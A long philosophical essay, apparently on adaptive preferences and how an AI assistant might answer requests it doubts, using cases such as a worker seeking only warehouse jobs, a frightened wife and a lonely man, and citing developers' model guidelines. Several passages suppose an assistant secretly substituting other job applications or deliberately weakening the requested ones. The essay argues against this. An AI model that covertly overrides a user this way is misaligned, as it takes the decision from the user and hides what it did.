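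Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to someone who has revealed nothing about their preferences is discrimination, even if women do care more about flexibility on average and the models are therefore making a reasonable guess. They add that workplace norms and expectations about childcare help to shape those preferences, and they cite research in which the gender difference in preferences for family-friendly terms shrank when the long-term cost in pay was more obvious. If some women have adapted to lower pay, a model that learned from what women usually ask for could treat a woman who had never adapted as if she had.

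Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice. If a man and a woman both followed it and each got exactly the salary recommended to them, with raises of 3% a year, the average gap would cost the woman about $67,000 over ten years.

Gender seems to affect the advice less when a model has only an ordinary conversation to judge from. Neplenbroek and colleagues added salary questions to real conversations with three fairly small models. Where they found significant differences, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged only $342. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better. Models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxuries and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or job searches. The worker could get a lower salary recommendation just because they had asked the same assistant for help finding a job.

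A model may make wrong assumptions about users even when they say who they are. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found that stereotypical content could lead every model they tested to assume a different gender from the one the user had stated.

Such advice could help create the kind of preference the assistant is supposed to detect. Suppose the assistant suggests warehouse jobs because the worker has mentioned money troubles. The worker applies, gets one, and comes back a year later asking for another. The chat history now contains two requests for warehouse work and none for anything else, which looks like a stable preference. Villiger describes a similar problem with film recommendations. A system can improve its predictions by changing what people like, since people tend to grow fonder of things they see often. Requests that followed an assistant's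 suggestions should therefore count for less than those the worker made before using it.

### What the assistant gains by asking

An assistant could ask the worker why they want only these jobs. The carer would probably mention their father, and the former manager might say they had tried management and hated it. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) found that models that often asked clarifying questions before advising on major decisions seemed to be safer. This is a correlation, so the questions may not have made those models safer, and an AI judge did the scoring.

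In the invented example, suppose the assistant asks this question whenever the detector flags a request. Of the 40 people with adaptive preferences, 30 reply that nobody would give them a better job, and so do 10 of the other 95. Then 75% of the people who give this reply have adaptive preferences, compared with 30% of everyone the detector flagged. The assistant also asks 95 people an unnecessary question, which does little harm unless it makes them feel that they have to justify themselves. The remaining 10 people with adaptive preferences give an everyday reason, such as a short commute, and the assistant can't distinguish them from people who really are choosing for that reason.

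*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover unstated preferences by talking to a user, although their success varied a lot between tasks. However, GPT-4o played the user, and the tasks had correct answers. A worker who has never seriously considered a better job may not have a settled preference to uncover.

A written explanation may not add much either. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, people's instructions improved an AI agent's predictions by only six percentage points over knowing nothing about the person. Two past choices were as useful as those instructions, so the assistant might learn more by showing the worker two job adverts than by asking for an explanation. Suppose both jobs have the same hours and commute, and the worker imagines being certain to get either one. If they pick the better-paid job, their request probably reflected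 low expectations, not a lack of interest. If they pick the warehouse job, the reason can't be the commute, the hours or fear of rejection, but they might just dislike offices. The worker's choice would be hypothetical, though, whereas the lottery choices could affect how much people were paid.

Asking can also spare people an unpleasant surprise. When Monteiro and colleagues' tool flagged one participant as possibly socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." The lonely man might prefer a question he can decline to answer.

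Asking questions works badly when the person can't answer freely. If the frightened woman's husband reads her messages, she may not tell an assistant that she is afraid of him, so her silence would not be evidence that she is safe.

In the worker's case, asking about beliefs may be more useful than asking about wants. The assistant can ask whether the worker thinks a better employer would hire them, and compare the answer with evidence about who is getting hired. It can do this without knowing whether the preference is adaptive.

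## What an assistant may do about a doubtful request

An assistant that can't tell why the worker wants only warehouse jobs still has to reply. Under Premise 4, it would be allowed to do something other than satisfy that want, such as add a sentence about the job market or secretly apply for different jobs. These two responses need very different justifications.

### Seven possible responses

The table lists seven ways to respond to the worker, roughly in order of how far each departs from the request.

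| Response | What the worker would get | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Three good applications | The request itself |
| Comply and add information | The applications, and news that local employers have changed whom they hire | A chance that the worker doesn't know this |
| Ask about aims | A question about what the worker wants from a job | Real doubt about what would help |
| Show other options | Adverts for better-paid jobs with the same hours | A chance that the worker thinks no such jobs exist |
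| Comply in part | The applications, without a false qualification that the worker wanted to include | An objection to one part of the task |
| Openly decline | A refusal and the reason for it | Serious harm to the worker or someone else |
| Secretly substitute something else | Applications for jobs the worker didn't choose, or deliberately weak ones for the warehouse jobs | Nothing short of a lost authority to decide, and probably not even that |

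The order is rough because timing also matters. A question asked after the assistant has finished three applications takes the worker almost no effort to answer. The assistant departs much further from the request if it asks the same question but won't start until the worker explains themselves.

If a worker's preference has weak evidential authority, that is enough to justify adding information, asking a question or showing other options, since all of these leave the decision with the worker. These steps can also be right when the preference has lost none of its authority. For example, the worker who looks after their father during the day is making a forced trade-off, and may find an advert for a better job with night shifts especially useful.

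Declining openly doesn't take the decision away from the worker either, so it can be justified even if the worker hasn't lost the authority to decide. But it rarely helps, because a worker without an application for a warehouse job is no closer to a better one. Enoch thinks we have less reason to help with a project that someone has only because of an injustice, but the worker also needs wages, and the injustice doesn't weaken that reason to help.

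An assistant may respond differently when a request is dangerous. Suppose the hungry woman asks for a plan to live on 600 calories a day so that her sons can have second helpings. An assistant could decline to write the plan, explain why, and suggest some cheap meals that would feed everyone. It would decline because the plan would make her ill, and it should give much the same answer to a wrestler who wants to reach a lower weight class. In both cases, it can decide without working out whether the preference is adaptive.

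Secret substitution takes the decision away from the worker and hides this from them. Some people do lose the authority to decide, such as the patients with severe dementia whom Dworkin discusses. But the decision then normally goes to a relative, a doctor or a court rather than to the patient's chatbot, and whoever decides can find out about the person and must answer for the choice.

### Why doubt supports informing more than overriding

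In an invented example, an assistant suspects that 100 workers have preferences that are bad for them, and it is right about 30. If it tells all 100 about better jobs, the 30 gain an average of only 4 points each, because many ignore the news, and the other 70 lose 1 point each from irritation. The net gain is 120 − 70 = 50 points.

If the assistant instead secretly applies for better jobs, each of the 30 gains 10 points, but each of the other 70 loses 20 because they miss out on a job they had good reason to want. The total is 300 − 1,400, a loss of 1,100 points. With these scores, informing people does more good than harm if the assistant is right more than a fifth of the time, while overriding them does so only if it is right more than two thirds of the time.

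The difference is mainly that when the assistant is wrong, people can ignore information they don't need but can't stop an application they don't know about.

But this argument depends on detectors being unreliable. If the assistant were right about 95 of the 100 workers, secretly applying would gain 950 − 100 = 850 points, while informing them would gain only 380 − 5 = 375. Anyone who valued preferences only as evidence would have to favour overriding them. The workers' authority to decide would still be a reason against doing so because, as with Dworkin's smokers, better evidence about what is good for them would not give an assistant the right to choose their jobs.

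### Khader's procedure and what a chatbot can copy

Khader thinks outsiders should sometimes try to change people's harmful preferences, but should work with those people to do it. She calls her approach *deliberative perfectionism*. It is perfectionist because it starts from an idea of human flourishing, and deliberative because the people concerned help decide what flourishing means and how to pursue it. She designed it for public institutions, such as those running development projects.

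In an invented village where the women eat last and many are anaemic, the procedure might go like this:

1. An aid agency starts from a vague idea that almost everyone accepts, such as that people need enough food to stay healthy.
2. It checks whether it has misread the women. Perhaps they would gladly eat more, but their husbands would beat them for it.
3. It asks the women what they think a good life includes, and looks for ways in which they already pursue one. Several of them turn out to be hiding food for their daughters.
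4. The agency and the women choose an aim and a method together. The women reject a campaign to lecture their husbands, but they like the idea of a free midday meal at the school for girls and their mothers.
5. The agency pays for the meals and later checks whether the women are healthier.

The third step relies on Khader's view that people with these preferences usually fail to want their own good only in some respects. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she wants outsiders to build on the ways people already resist. She also thinks that some people with harmful preferences are choosing rationally, and that an institution should change only the conditions these people face. If the women eat last to avoid a beating, the agency should try to stop the beatings rather than change the women's opinions.

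Khader's procedure also judges success by flourishing. She criticises development organisations that lend women small sums and call this empowerment, because a husband can take the extra money his wife earns. In one of her cases, a woman's higher earnings lead to more violence at home. The reviewer objects that this example lets violent people determine what is good for their victims, and that the woman needs both the income and protection from violence. The objection seems right and fits Khader's own view that flourishing has many parts.

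Khader answers the charge of paternalism by pointing out that the people concerned help to choose both the ends and the means. This is a good answer for the village, provided the women can really say no. If the agency would withdraw its food aid unless they agreed to its campaign, the discussion would be a formality.

A chatbot can copy the manner of this procedure quite well. It can start from modest assumptions, such as that the worker wants to be safe and pay the rent, and let the worker say what else they want. If someone who says they have no ambition has also mentioned an evening course in bookkeeping, it can offer to help with that.

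Copying the agency's actions is much harder. A chatbot can't feed anyone or make a husband less violent, so it can do little for people whose main problem is their conditions except tell them who might help. It also usually talks to one person at a time, so the worker has to disagree with it alone and may give in because it sounds knowledgeable. The women in the village can disagree with the agency together, and may discover that half of them have been hiding food. A developer's own idea of flourishing, repeated across millions of conversations, may also replace the one that each user was supposed to help work out.

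### What developers tell their models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. The January 2026 version appears to be current. Anthropic wants Claude to consider the user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing.

Claude should respect the user's autonomy, meaning their right to make decisions about their own life. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it their way. Claude should also consider the user's wellbeing, giving weight to their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". In the document's example, a user says their boss will fire them unless the code works, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to mention it.

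Askell and colleagues also don't want Claude to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and they want it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. In the worker's case, this favours writing the applications, because the request is clear even though the reason isn't.

The rule about reliance comes closer to the problem of adaptive preferences. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and that is fine, but it's different if they have said they want to become a better programmer. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

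This rule works well for people whose reliance conflicts with something else they want. It protects people less when their ideals have adapted too. A woman brought up to believe that her judgement is worthless might, on reflection, endorse letting a chatbot make all her decisions. The document also allows for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in someone's interest, but that inference relies on the kind of outside judgement that the endorsement rule seemed to avoid.

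Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude can draw on what people have generally learned about being good for one another. They say people see fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Nearly everyone would agree, but these views seem to conflict over the lonely man's request. Writing his excuses might help to isolate him, and commenting on them might be moralising. Askell and colleagues deliberately leave the decision to Claude. They worry that a rigid rule, such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations, could teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

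OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* on October 29, 2026, so the version with the desktop example is no longer current. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is built around five main values, which ask a model to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support human agency, and show care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

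Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that bears most directly on premise 4. OpenAI rejects models that follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval, as well as a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it and help them reflect. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

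That last rule applies even if an assistant correctly predicts that the worker would want an office job after a month's thought. The worker hasn't had that month or made the decision, and might want to make it themselves. So the assistant can't justify applying for an office job now by claiming that it is only carrying out the worker's informed preference.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems easy, since most people know that anger passes. But the worker may never regret the three applications, however long they think about them, and an assistant can't expect a pause to reveal a preference that twenty years of rejections have worn away. The passage's instruction is still right in that case. The assistant should mention what the worker might not know and then leave the choice to them.

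OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the October revision, gives a further reason for restraint. OpenAI doesn't want to train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would put the company in charge of moral questions on a very large scale. Its example is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business. If a model shouldn't lecture someone who plans to sell cigarettes to other people, it is hard to see why it should lecture a worker whose choice mostly affects the worker.

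Assistants also differ in who can change their rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults, which users and developers can change. This is good for a worker who wants to hear no more about other jobs, but less good for the lonely man if the company behind his companion app can switch off a default that would have protected him. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict it too. Askell and colleagues say Claude should follow, for example, an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, but they add that businesses can't remove some user protections. Those protections should include basic safety information for a frightened woman.

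Models do not always follow these rules. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. In the tests described earlier, models told women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men, which no developer's rules recommend.

### Advisers that reason with the user

An ordinary user hasn't asked an assistant to compare their requests with their ideals, but some people might want an assistant that does this. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) proposes a personal AI adviser that helps people live by their own values, unlike a generic adviser with a built-in doctrine such as utilitarianism or Calvinism.

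The adviser would use interviews, questionnaires and perhaps records of the user's online activity to build two models, one of the user as they are now and one of the person they would like to be. It would then give the advice it expects to narrow the gap between the two. For example, a user staying with a generous host might ask whether to eat the meat dish. If they hope to become vegetarian, the adviser has a reason to suggest declining. If they also hope to become a more gracious guest, their ideals conflict, and measuring the gap won't determine which advice to give.

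People's ideals also change, which creates what Lang calls the *Anchoring Problem*. An adviser could "drop anchor" and hold users to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values they have now. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar choice between initial and real-time reward. If a user started out wanting to be vegetarian, an adviser that drops anchor would keep urging vegetarianism even after the user had thought carefully and changed their mind, while one that chases the horizon would stop the first time the user ordered a burger.

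Lang proposes that the adviser reason with the user about which of these has happened. If a user says they value their friends but has turned down every invitation since March, the adviser might point this out and ask whether their values have changed or they are just finding it hard to live up to them. This gives the adviser more authority than a flatterer and less than a guardian. The user takes part in the decision, which should make it harder for the adviser to take over their values.

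This is a good way to handle conflicts between what people want and what they aspire to, but many adaptive preferences involve no such conflict. A worker who has given up on better jobs may also have stopped aspiring to them, so the two models would match and the adviser would have nothing to raise. Lang also wants an adviser to be wary of radical changes without a radical justification. That would protect someone from a passing enthusiasm, but it could hold back a worker who suddenly wants a promotion after years of expecting nothing.

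Lang assumes that people choose to use such an adviser. By doing so, they invite it to question them, unlike someone who just wants three job applications.

### The frightened wife

Suppose the woman who asks how to stop annoying her husband mentions that he frightens her and that he controls her money. A list of ten ways to be less annoying would treat his temper as her fault. A refusal would leave her with no help tonight, when keeping him calm may be the safest thing she can do. An assistant might instead reply:

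> Can he see this conversation? If he might, it's safer to use a phone or computer he can't check. If you need to keep things calm tonight, it may help to put off difficult subjects and stay where you can get out easily. But you say he frightens you and controls your money. Both can be signs of abuse, and you aren't responsible for how he behaves. Has he hurt you or threatened to? A domestic abuse helpline can talk through your options, whether or not you want to leave. If you're in danger now, call the emergency services.

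This reply answers her question, adds information, asks about the danger and mentions an option she hadn't raised. It doesn't tell her to leave, partly because leaving a violent partner can be dangerous without a plan. The reply still carries some risk because her partner may read it. An assistant that knew he was monitoring her messages should say less and focus on finding her a safer way to get help.

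The danger justifies speaking up. Baber might say that the user has always wanted a safe home and is making the best of a bad situation, while Nussbaum might say that she has come to see fear as a normal part of marriage. The assistant doesn't have to choose between these views, because its reply would be right either way. If she had said only that her husband hated her humming, the assistant should probably just suggest that she hum less.

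### The lonely man

The lonely man wants help declining an invitation so that he can talk to the chatbot. The chatbot could write:

> You could send this: "Thanks for asking me. I'm staying in on Friday, but I hope you have a good time." If you'd like them to ask again, you could add "Let's do something another week." You said you want to keep Friday free to talk to me. That's up to you, but you can talk to me any other day, and this invitation is only for Friday. Do you usually enjoy these evenings once you're there?

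He gets the message he asked for, and he can use or delete the extra line. If the chatbot had added "please ask me again" to the message without telling him, it would have substituted its own judgement for his, even though the change is small and might do him good.

The chatbot has a reason to speak here that a friend wouldn't have, because its developer may profit from the evenings he spends with it. He therefore deserves a fair comparison, just as a customer deserves to hear about the cheaper product from a salesperson on commission. In its explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. The chatbot's reply would be the same whether loneliness or the chatbot created his want, and whether or not anything is wrong with that want.

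If he answers that he hates these evenings, the chatbot should believe him and might ask what sort of company he does like. If he says that he used to enjoy them but now feels uneasy whenever he is away from the chatbot, it has a much better reason to raise the subject again. The chatbot should not tell him in either case that it would miss him.

### The worker

The worker asked for three applications and said they weren't interested in anything better paid. Suppose the assistant has good evidence that local employers changed their hiring last spring. It could write the applications as well as it can and then add:

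> All three applications are ready. You mentioned that better employers kept turning you down. Last spring, two of them changed how they hire, and they have since taken on several people with your qualifications. One has night shifts. I can show you those jobs if you're interested. Otherwise, I'll keep looking for warehouse work.

This reply works for all three people who might have sent the message, so the assistant doesn't need to guess which one it is talking to. The former manager who hated managing loses only a few seconds. The carer learns about a job with night shifts, and the worker who gave up after years of rejections learns that the reason for giving up may no longer apply.

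The reply is justified because it gives the worker information they lack, so an assistant without such information should say less. "You could do better than this" would give the worker no information about employers and would imply that something was wrong with the jobs they had chosen. If the assistant doesn't know whether hiring has changed, it could offer to check.

### Whether unrequested advice is disrespectful

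The extra sentences in these cases are unrequested advice, which can imply that the user hasn't thought of the obvious. People with unusual lives hear a lot of such advice. A deaf person or a nun may have heard the same suggestion a hundred times, and an assistant that repeats it has no information about the earlier ones. A condescending careers adviser annoys a few clients a day, but an assistant with the same habit could annoy millions of people, and would probably annoy some groups much more than others.

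Silence can also be condescending. A careers adviser who doesn't mention a good job because he thinks people like this worker never want such jobs has decided for the worker. Askell and colleagues compare a good assistant to a friend with a doctor's or lawyer's knowledge, who speaks frankly and gives an opinion where it is relevant. If a friend knew that the airport would close overnight and said nothing while you booked the flight, you wouldn't appreciate the silence as respect for your autonomy.

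This reply is a better defence of giving information than of giving advice, and it doesn't justify giving all information. Telling a newly engaged couple the divorce rate is informative but rude. One test is whether the assistant would mention the same fact to someone whose choice it didn't doubt. It would tell any traveller about the airport and any jobseeker about an employer that had started hiring people like them. It wouldn't tell every philosophy student what engineers earn, so it shouldn't single out the ones it thinks have settled for philosophy.

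People can also refuse the information. If the worker says to stop mentioning other jobs, the assistant should stop, even if it still suspects that the preference is adaptive. If the frightened woman says that she doesn't want to discuss her husband's behaviour, the assistant should respect that too and go on helping her. But her case differs from the worker's because the danger can increase. If she writes a week later that he has started choking her, the assistant should tell her plainly that her life may be in danger, and how to get help.

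## Calling preferences adaptive in order to override them

An assistant that stops mentioning better jobs because the worker asked it to is taking the worker at their word. It could instead have taken the request as a symptom, since people who have given up after years of rejections might well say that they don't want to hear any more. Anyone who suspects that a preference is adaptive can explain away almost everything its holder says in its defence. As an argument, the danger looks like this:

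1. Calling a preference adaptive, in the bad sense, means treating it as poor evidence of what is good for its holder.
2. Whatever shaped the preference may also have shaped the holder's opinion of it, so their denial that it is adaptive is poor evidence too.
3. So nothing the holder says can count against the label.
4. So people with power can apply the label to any preference they dislike, and then override it.

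The step from 2 to 3 is a mistake, because poor evidence is still evidence. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that the worker's preference is adaptive. It expects 70% of people with adaptive preferences to deny having one, compared with 84% of everyone else. A denial then lowers the chance to about 26%, and an admission raises it to about 45%. If an admission would count in favour of the label, a denial has to count against it, at least a little. The reply "you would say that, wouldn't you?" sounds good, but people who rely on it can easily end up with a claim that nothing could disprove.

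### Speaking for someone's "real" self

Isaiah Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his inaugural lecture at Oxford, traced a similar mistake in politics. He distinguished negative freedom, which is the absence of interference by other people, from positive freedom, which is being one's own master. The idea of self-mastery tempts people to divide a person in two, into a rational or "higher" self that ought to rule and a self full of passing desires that ought to obey. Somebody else can then claim to speak for the higher self. Applied to the worker, the reasoning might go:

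- An office job would be good for this worker.
- The worker would want one if they were wiser.
- So the worker's real self already wants one.
- So making the worker take one is not coercion.

Berlin accepts that the first two claims can be true, and even that coercing people for their own good may sometimes benefit them and enlarge their liberty. He objects to the third claim, which equates what people would choose if they were different with what they choose now, and he calls this a "monstrous impersonation". Anyone who accepts the third claim can dismiss the worker's complaint by saying that nobody forced the worker to do anything. In a 1962 television interview, Berlin allowed that there are good reasons to curtail freedom, but added that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom" (reproduced on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page).

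Most philosophers who worry about adaptive preferences stop at the second claim. Khader, for example, claims in her definition only that people might give up a preference under better conditions. Baber comes closer to the third claim, since she thinks Jayamma preferred a better job all along, even though Jayamma never asked for one. But Baber means that Jayamma would take the job if someone offered it, which an observer could check. Nobody can check what a "real self" wants if it might still want the job when the actual person turns it down.

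Berlin was writing about governments, which can use force. An assistant usually can't, but it doesn't need force to override users' preferences if they have already handed it the task. For example, an assistant that applies for office jobs in the worker's name has literally impersonated them.

### Dupes, prisoners and people who need saving

Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, describes two figures that she thinks recur in discussions of women in other cultures. The *prisoner of patriarchy* veils only because someone forces her to, and would otherwise want what the observer wants. The *dupe of patriarchy* veils because she accepts every value of her culture. Only the dupe has an adaptive preference, and Narayan thinks most real women fit neither description.

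The Sufi Pirzadi women she writes about complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains, and joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They call themselves "frogs in a well" because seclusion has kept them ignorant of much that goes on around them. But some also like being able to go out without changing out of their housework clothes. Others tell their husbands they are going to the bazaar and sneak off to the cinema with a friend.

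Narayan describes such women as choosing a bundle. They want some parts of it but not others, and they lack the power to separate them. An observer who has decided that these women are dupes is unlikely to ask about drains and cinemas, and so will miss the evidence that they are not.

Narayan opposes using the law to stop women veiling, and asks readers to imagine police chasing women who wear make-up and manhandling them while scrubbing their faces. But she supports giving women more education, work and legal protection, which would let them change the bundle themselves. Her evidence is limited because a woman can see through some of what her community taught her but not the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also observes that minimal accounts of autonomy like Narayan's overlook the complex effects of oppressive conditions. Still, the women's complaints show that they can judge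 their own customs, so an outsider has no excuse for not asking them.

Outsiders can do harm when they don't ask the people they are trying to help. In 2002, an Islamic court in northern Nigeria sentenced Amina Lawal, a divorced woman who had given birth outside marriage, to death by stoning. Thousands of people around the world signed an electronic petition to save her. Then two Nigerian activists whose organisations were supporting Lawal asked for the protest letters to stop. The petition contained errors, including a claim that the execution was imminent, and it was putting her in more danger. The activists wrote of an "unbecoming arrogance" in assuming that outsiders always know better than those directly involved.

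In *Saving Amina*, the philosopher Alison Jaggar (2005) sees some of the same attitude in Western philosophy. She observes that when critics point out that many poor women don't accept Nussbaum's capabilities as universal values, Nussbaum answers that injustice may have corrupted those women's preferences. This may be true of some of the women, but the answer is also a convenient way to deal with people who disagree.

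Jaggar argued this point in a 2006 article on how Nussbaum justifies her list of capabilities. Nussbaum uses people's desires as secondary support for the list, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* explains, she counts only informed ones. Jaggar objects that this gives the list's supporters "final authority" over how much other people's views count. Suppose the women of a village say that something important is missing from the list. If Nussbaum's followers decide that the women's desires are uninformed, they exclude the women from the procedure that might have corrected the list.

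Nussbaum is partly protected against this because she calls her list provisional and wants to rely on people who have tested their intuitions against competing beliefs, though somebody has to choose those people. Jaggar doesn't reject the capabilities, but she wants dialogue to be the main way of justifying them.

She also accepts that outsiders' criticism of local customs is often well deserved. "Listen to the locals" would not have settled what to do about Lawal, because both the judges who sentenced her and the activists who defended her were local. Following that advice would only have meant that the petitioners checked their facts with Lawal's supporters first.

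Jaggar also objects that people who concentrate on what is wrong with a culture may overlook what keeps its members poor. Nigeria has large oil revenues, yet its real income per person fell by 22% between 1977 and 1998. Jaggar partly blames international rules that reward whoever seizes power. Similarly, an assistant focused on diagnosing the worker's low expectations may give too little attention to the employers who turned the worker away.

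### Theories that make oppressed people easier to overrule

A theory of autonomy can encourage overriding people's preferences even if its supporters oppose doing so. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, criticises theories on which autonomy partly consists of living under decent social conditions. On such a theory, two women could think about their lives equally well, and one would be less autonomous just because her society oppresses her.

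The theory is meant to describe a wrong done to a woman with few options, but Khader argues that it makes oppressed people targets of "promiscuous paternalism". On this theory, she is less autonomous than a rich man, so if autonomy entitles people to run their own lives, she has less of a claim to run hers. Other people also have a reason to trust her testimony less than his. The usual objection to coercing her, that it violates her autonomy, becomes much weaker, and someone could even argue that forcing new opportunities on her makes her more autonomous.

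Khader adds that the theory obscures what people lose through interference. She imagines a woman called Lydia who has come to enjoy straightening her hair and being agreeable, partly because sexist and racist norms reward both. Banning such beauty practices might give women more options in the long run, but it would take away something Lydia cares about now. If we count the new options as extra autonomy for her, we may not notice that loss.

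One defence, from the philosopher Natalie Stoljar, is that people need only the freedom to do otherwise, and nobody has to make them use it. This is close to Elster's condition for ruling out adaptation. Khader replies that opportunities sometimes depend on coercion. For example, compulsory vaccination is the surest way to give people the opportunity to avoid rubella. Someone who values opportunities as part of autonomy therefore needs a separate reason not to impose them, and Khader thinks the reasons offered are mostly ad hoc.

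Narayan's argument shows that these theories of autonomy are dangerous to act on, not that they are false. She accepts arguing from consequences because she thinks we have some choice about what to mean by autonomy and should consider what will happen if we choose badly. A critic could keep the theory and protect people on other grounds. Narayan suggests one such ground when she says that liberals should protect liberty itself, and not only autonomy.

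Khader still uses the idea of adaptive preferences, and denies only that adapting makes people worse judges of the facts about their own situation.

### Disabled people who say their lives are good

Most philosophers who wrote about well-being used to treat disability simply as something that reduces it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* (2016). Many disabled people disagree. A common reply is that they have adapted to their disabilities, so their contentment proves little.

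Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects that this reply works only if we already know that being disabled is bad for people, which is something disabled people's accounts of their lives were supposed to help us find out. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes a comparison from Barnes. Most people now think it is common sense that being disabled is worse than not being disabled, just as most people in the 1950s thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight. A psychiatrist in 1955 could have told a contented gay man, with just as much confidence, that he had merely got used to his condition.

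This comparison shows that common sense can be badly wrong about whose life is going well, but not that it is wrong about every disability. Some disabilities involve severe pain, which would be bad in any society.

There is also evidence that outsiders underrate disabled people's lives. For a study published in 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger held semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent. In 2021, Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues published a survey of 714 practising physicians in the United States. *Surrogate Wars*, an article on conflicts over end-of-life care, reports that 82.4% of them thought disabled people have a worse quality of life than other people.

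These two results don't strictly conflict, because a life can be good and still be worse than it would have been without the disability. Also, nearly half of the interviewees did not call their quality of life good. *Surrogate Wars* cites a more informative comparison, apparently from a 1994 study of emergency staff. Only 18% of the staff imagined they would be glad to be alive with a severe spinal cord injury, whereas 92% of people who had one were glad to be alive.

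Even if the 92% had adapted, the staff were predicting how they themselves would feel, and if they would have adapted too, most of them predicted wrongly. The possibility of adaptation is a better reason not to conclude that the injury does no harm, since people can be glad to be alive and still want very much to walk.

Mistakes like this can affect treatment. *Validated instruments used to measure attitudes of healthcare students and professionals*, a review of research on attitudes to physical disability, warns that a doctor who assumes a disabled patient's quality of life was already low may put off aggressive treatment of an acute problem. In *‘I Am Not The Doctor For You’* (Lagu, Haywood and colleagues, 2022), some physicians in three focus groups said they had tried to discharge disabled people from their practices. They mostly blamed workload, legal requirements and low payments, so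 a low opinion of disabled lives may not have been the reason. But a patient who has to persuade a doctor that their life is worth saving may find it harder if they are told they have only adapted to it.

### The deaf person and the nun

One could easily reason the same way about the deaf person who wants no information about cochlear implants. Perhaps they have got used to a world without sound and can no longer imagine wanting anything else. But they may have read about implants for years or tried one, or they may dislike surgery, or use sign language at work, in their marriage and with most of their friends. The request alone doesn't favour the first explanation over the others.

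If a deaf user asks an assistant not to bring up implants, the assistant should do as they ask. If they later want to know how to follow meetings at work, it can suggest captions, an interpreter or a change in how people take turns to speak. Adding "some people in your position find that implants help" would override a clear instruction because of a suspicion about where the user's preference came from.

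The answer changes slightly if the same person has a deaf baby and asks what decisions the family will face. Children generally benefit more from implants if they get them early, so if the assistant says nothing, the baby could lose an option before having any say. The assistant could mention that one decision about the baby is time-sensitive and involves the subject the parent asked it to avoid, then ask whether the parent wants to hear about it. It would do this for the baby's sake, and would have the same reason even if the parent's own preference were not adaptive.

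The novice nun may look like a better candidate for the label, because she is asking for help giving up some of her own judgement. Suppose she is annoyed that her superior has put her to work in the kitchen when she had hoped to teach. An assistant could ask what she finds hardest about it, and help her accept the decision or raise it in a way her order allows. Her annoyance is a small reason to trust her, because someone who had learned to like whatever she was given probably wouldn't be annoyed.

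The assistant should worry if her superior is keeping her passport or has forbidden her to see a doctor about a lump. Either fact would be equally alarming if she worked on a fishing boat or as a live-in nanny, and the assistant should respond the same way. It can help her get to a doctor without taking a view on obedience.

### Whose wants escape the label

Moving the nun to a fishing boat is one way to apply a *symmetry test*. Before calling a preference adaptive, the observer finds a more privileged or more conventional person whose preference has a similar history, and considers whether to call that preference adaptive too. The table gives some pairs.

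| Preference that attracts the label | Counterpart that seldom does | Difference that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| A nun obeys her superior | A junior lawyer gives up weekends because the partners expect it | What each would lose by leaving |
| A woman won't go out without a veil | A woman won't go to work without make-up | What happens to those who refuse |
| A worker never considers a well-paid job | A banker's son never considers a badly paid one | Whether the job pays the rent |
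| A villager keeps a minority religion | A senator keeps the majority's religion | What each was free to learn about alternatives |
| A deaf person feels no need to hear | A hearing person feels no need to sign | What each is unable to do as a result |

The preferences on the right also come from options, habits and pressures. A child who grows up in a large house may later find an ordinary flat unbearable. A member of the majority religion may never have met anyone who questioned it. Students whose friends all apply to the same few firms often come to want to work there too, and their parents are more likely to call this ambition than an adaptive preference.

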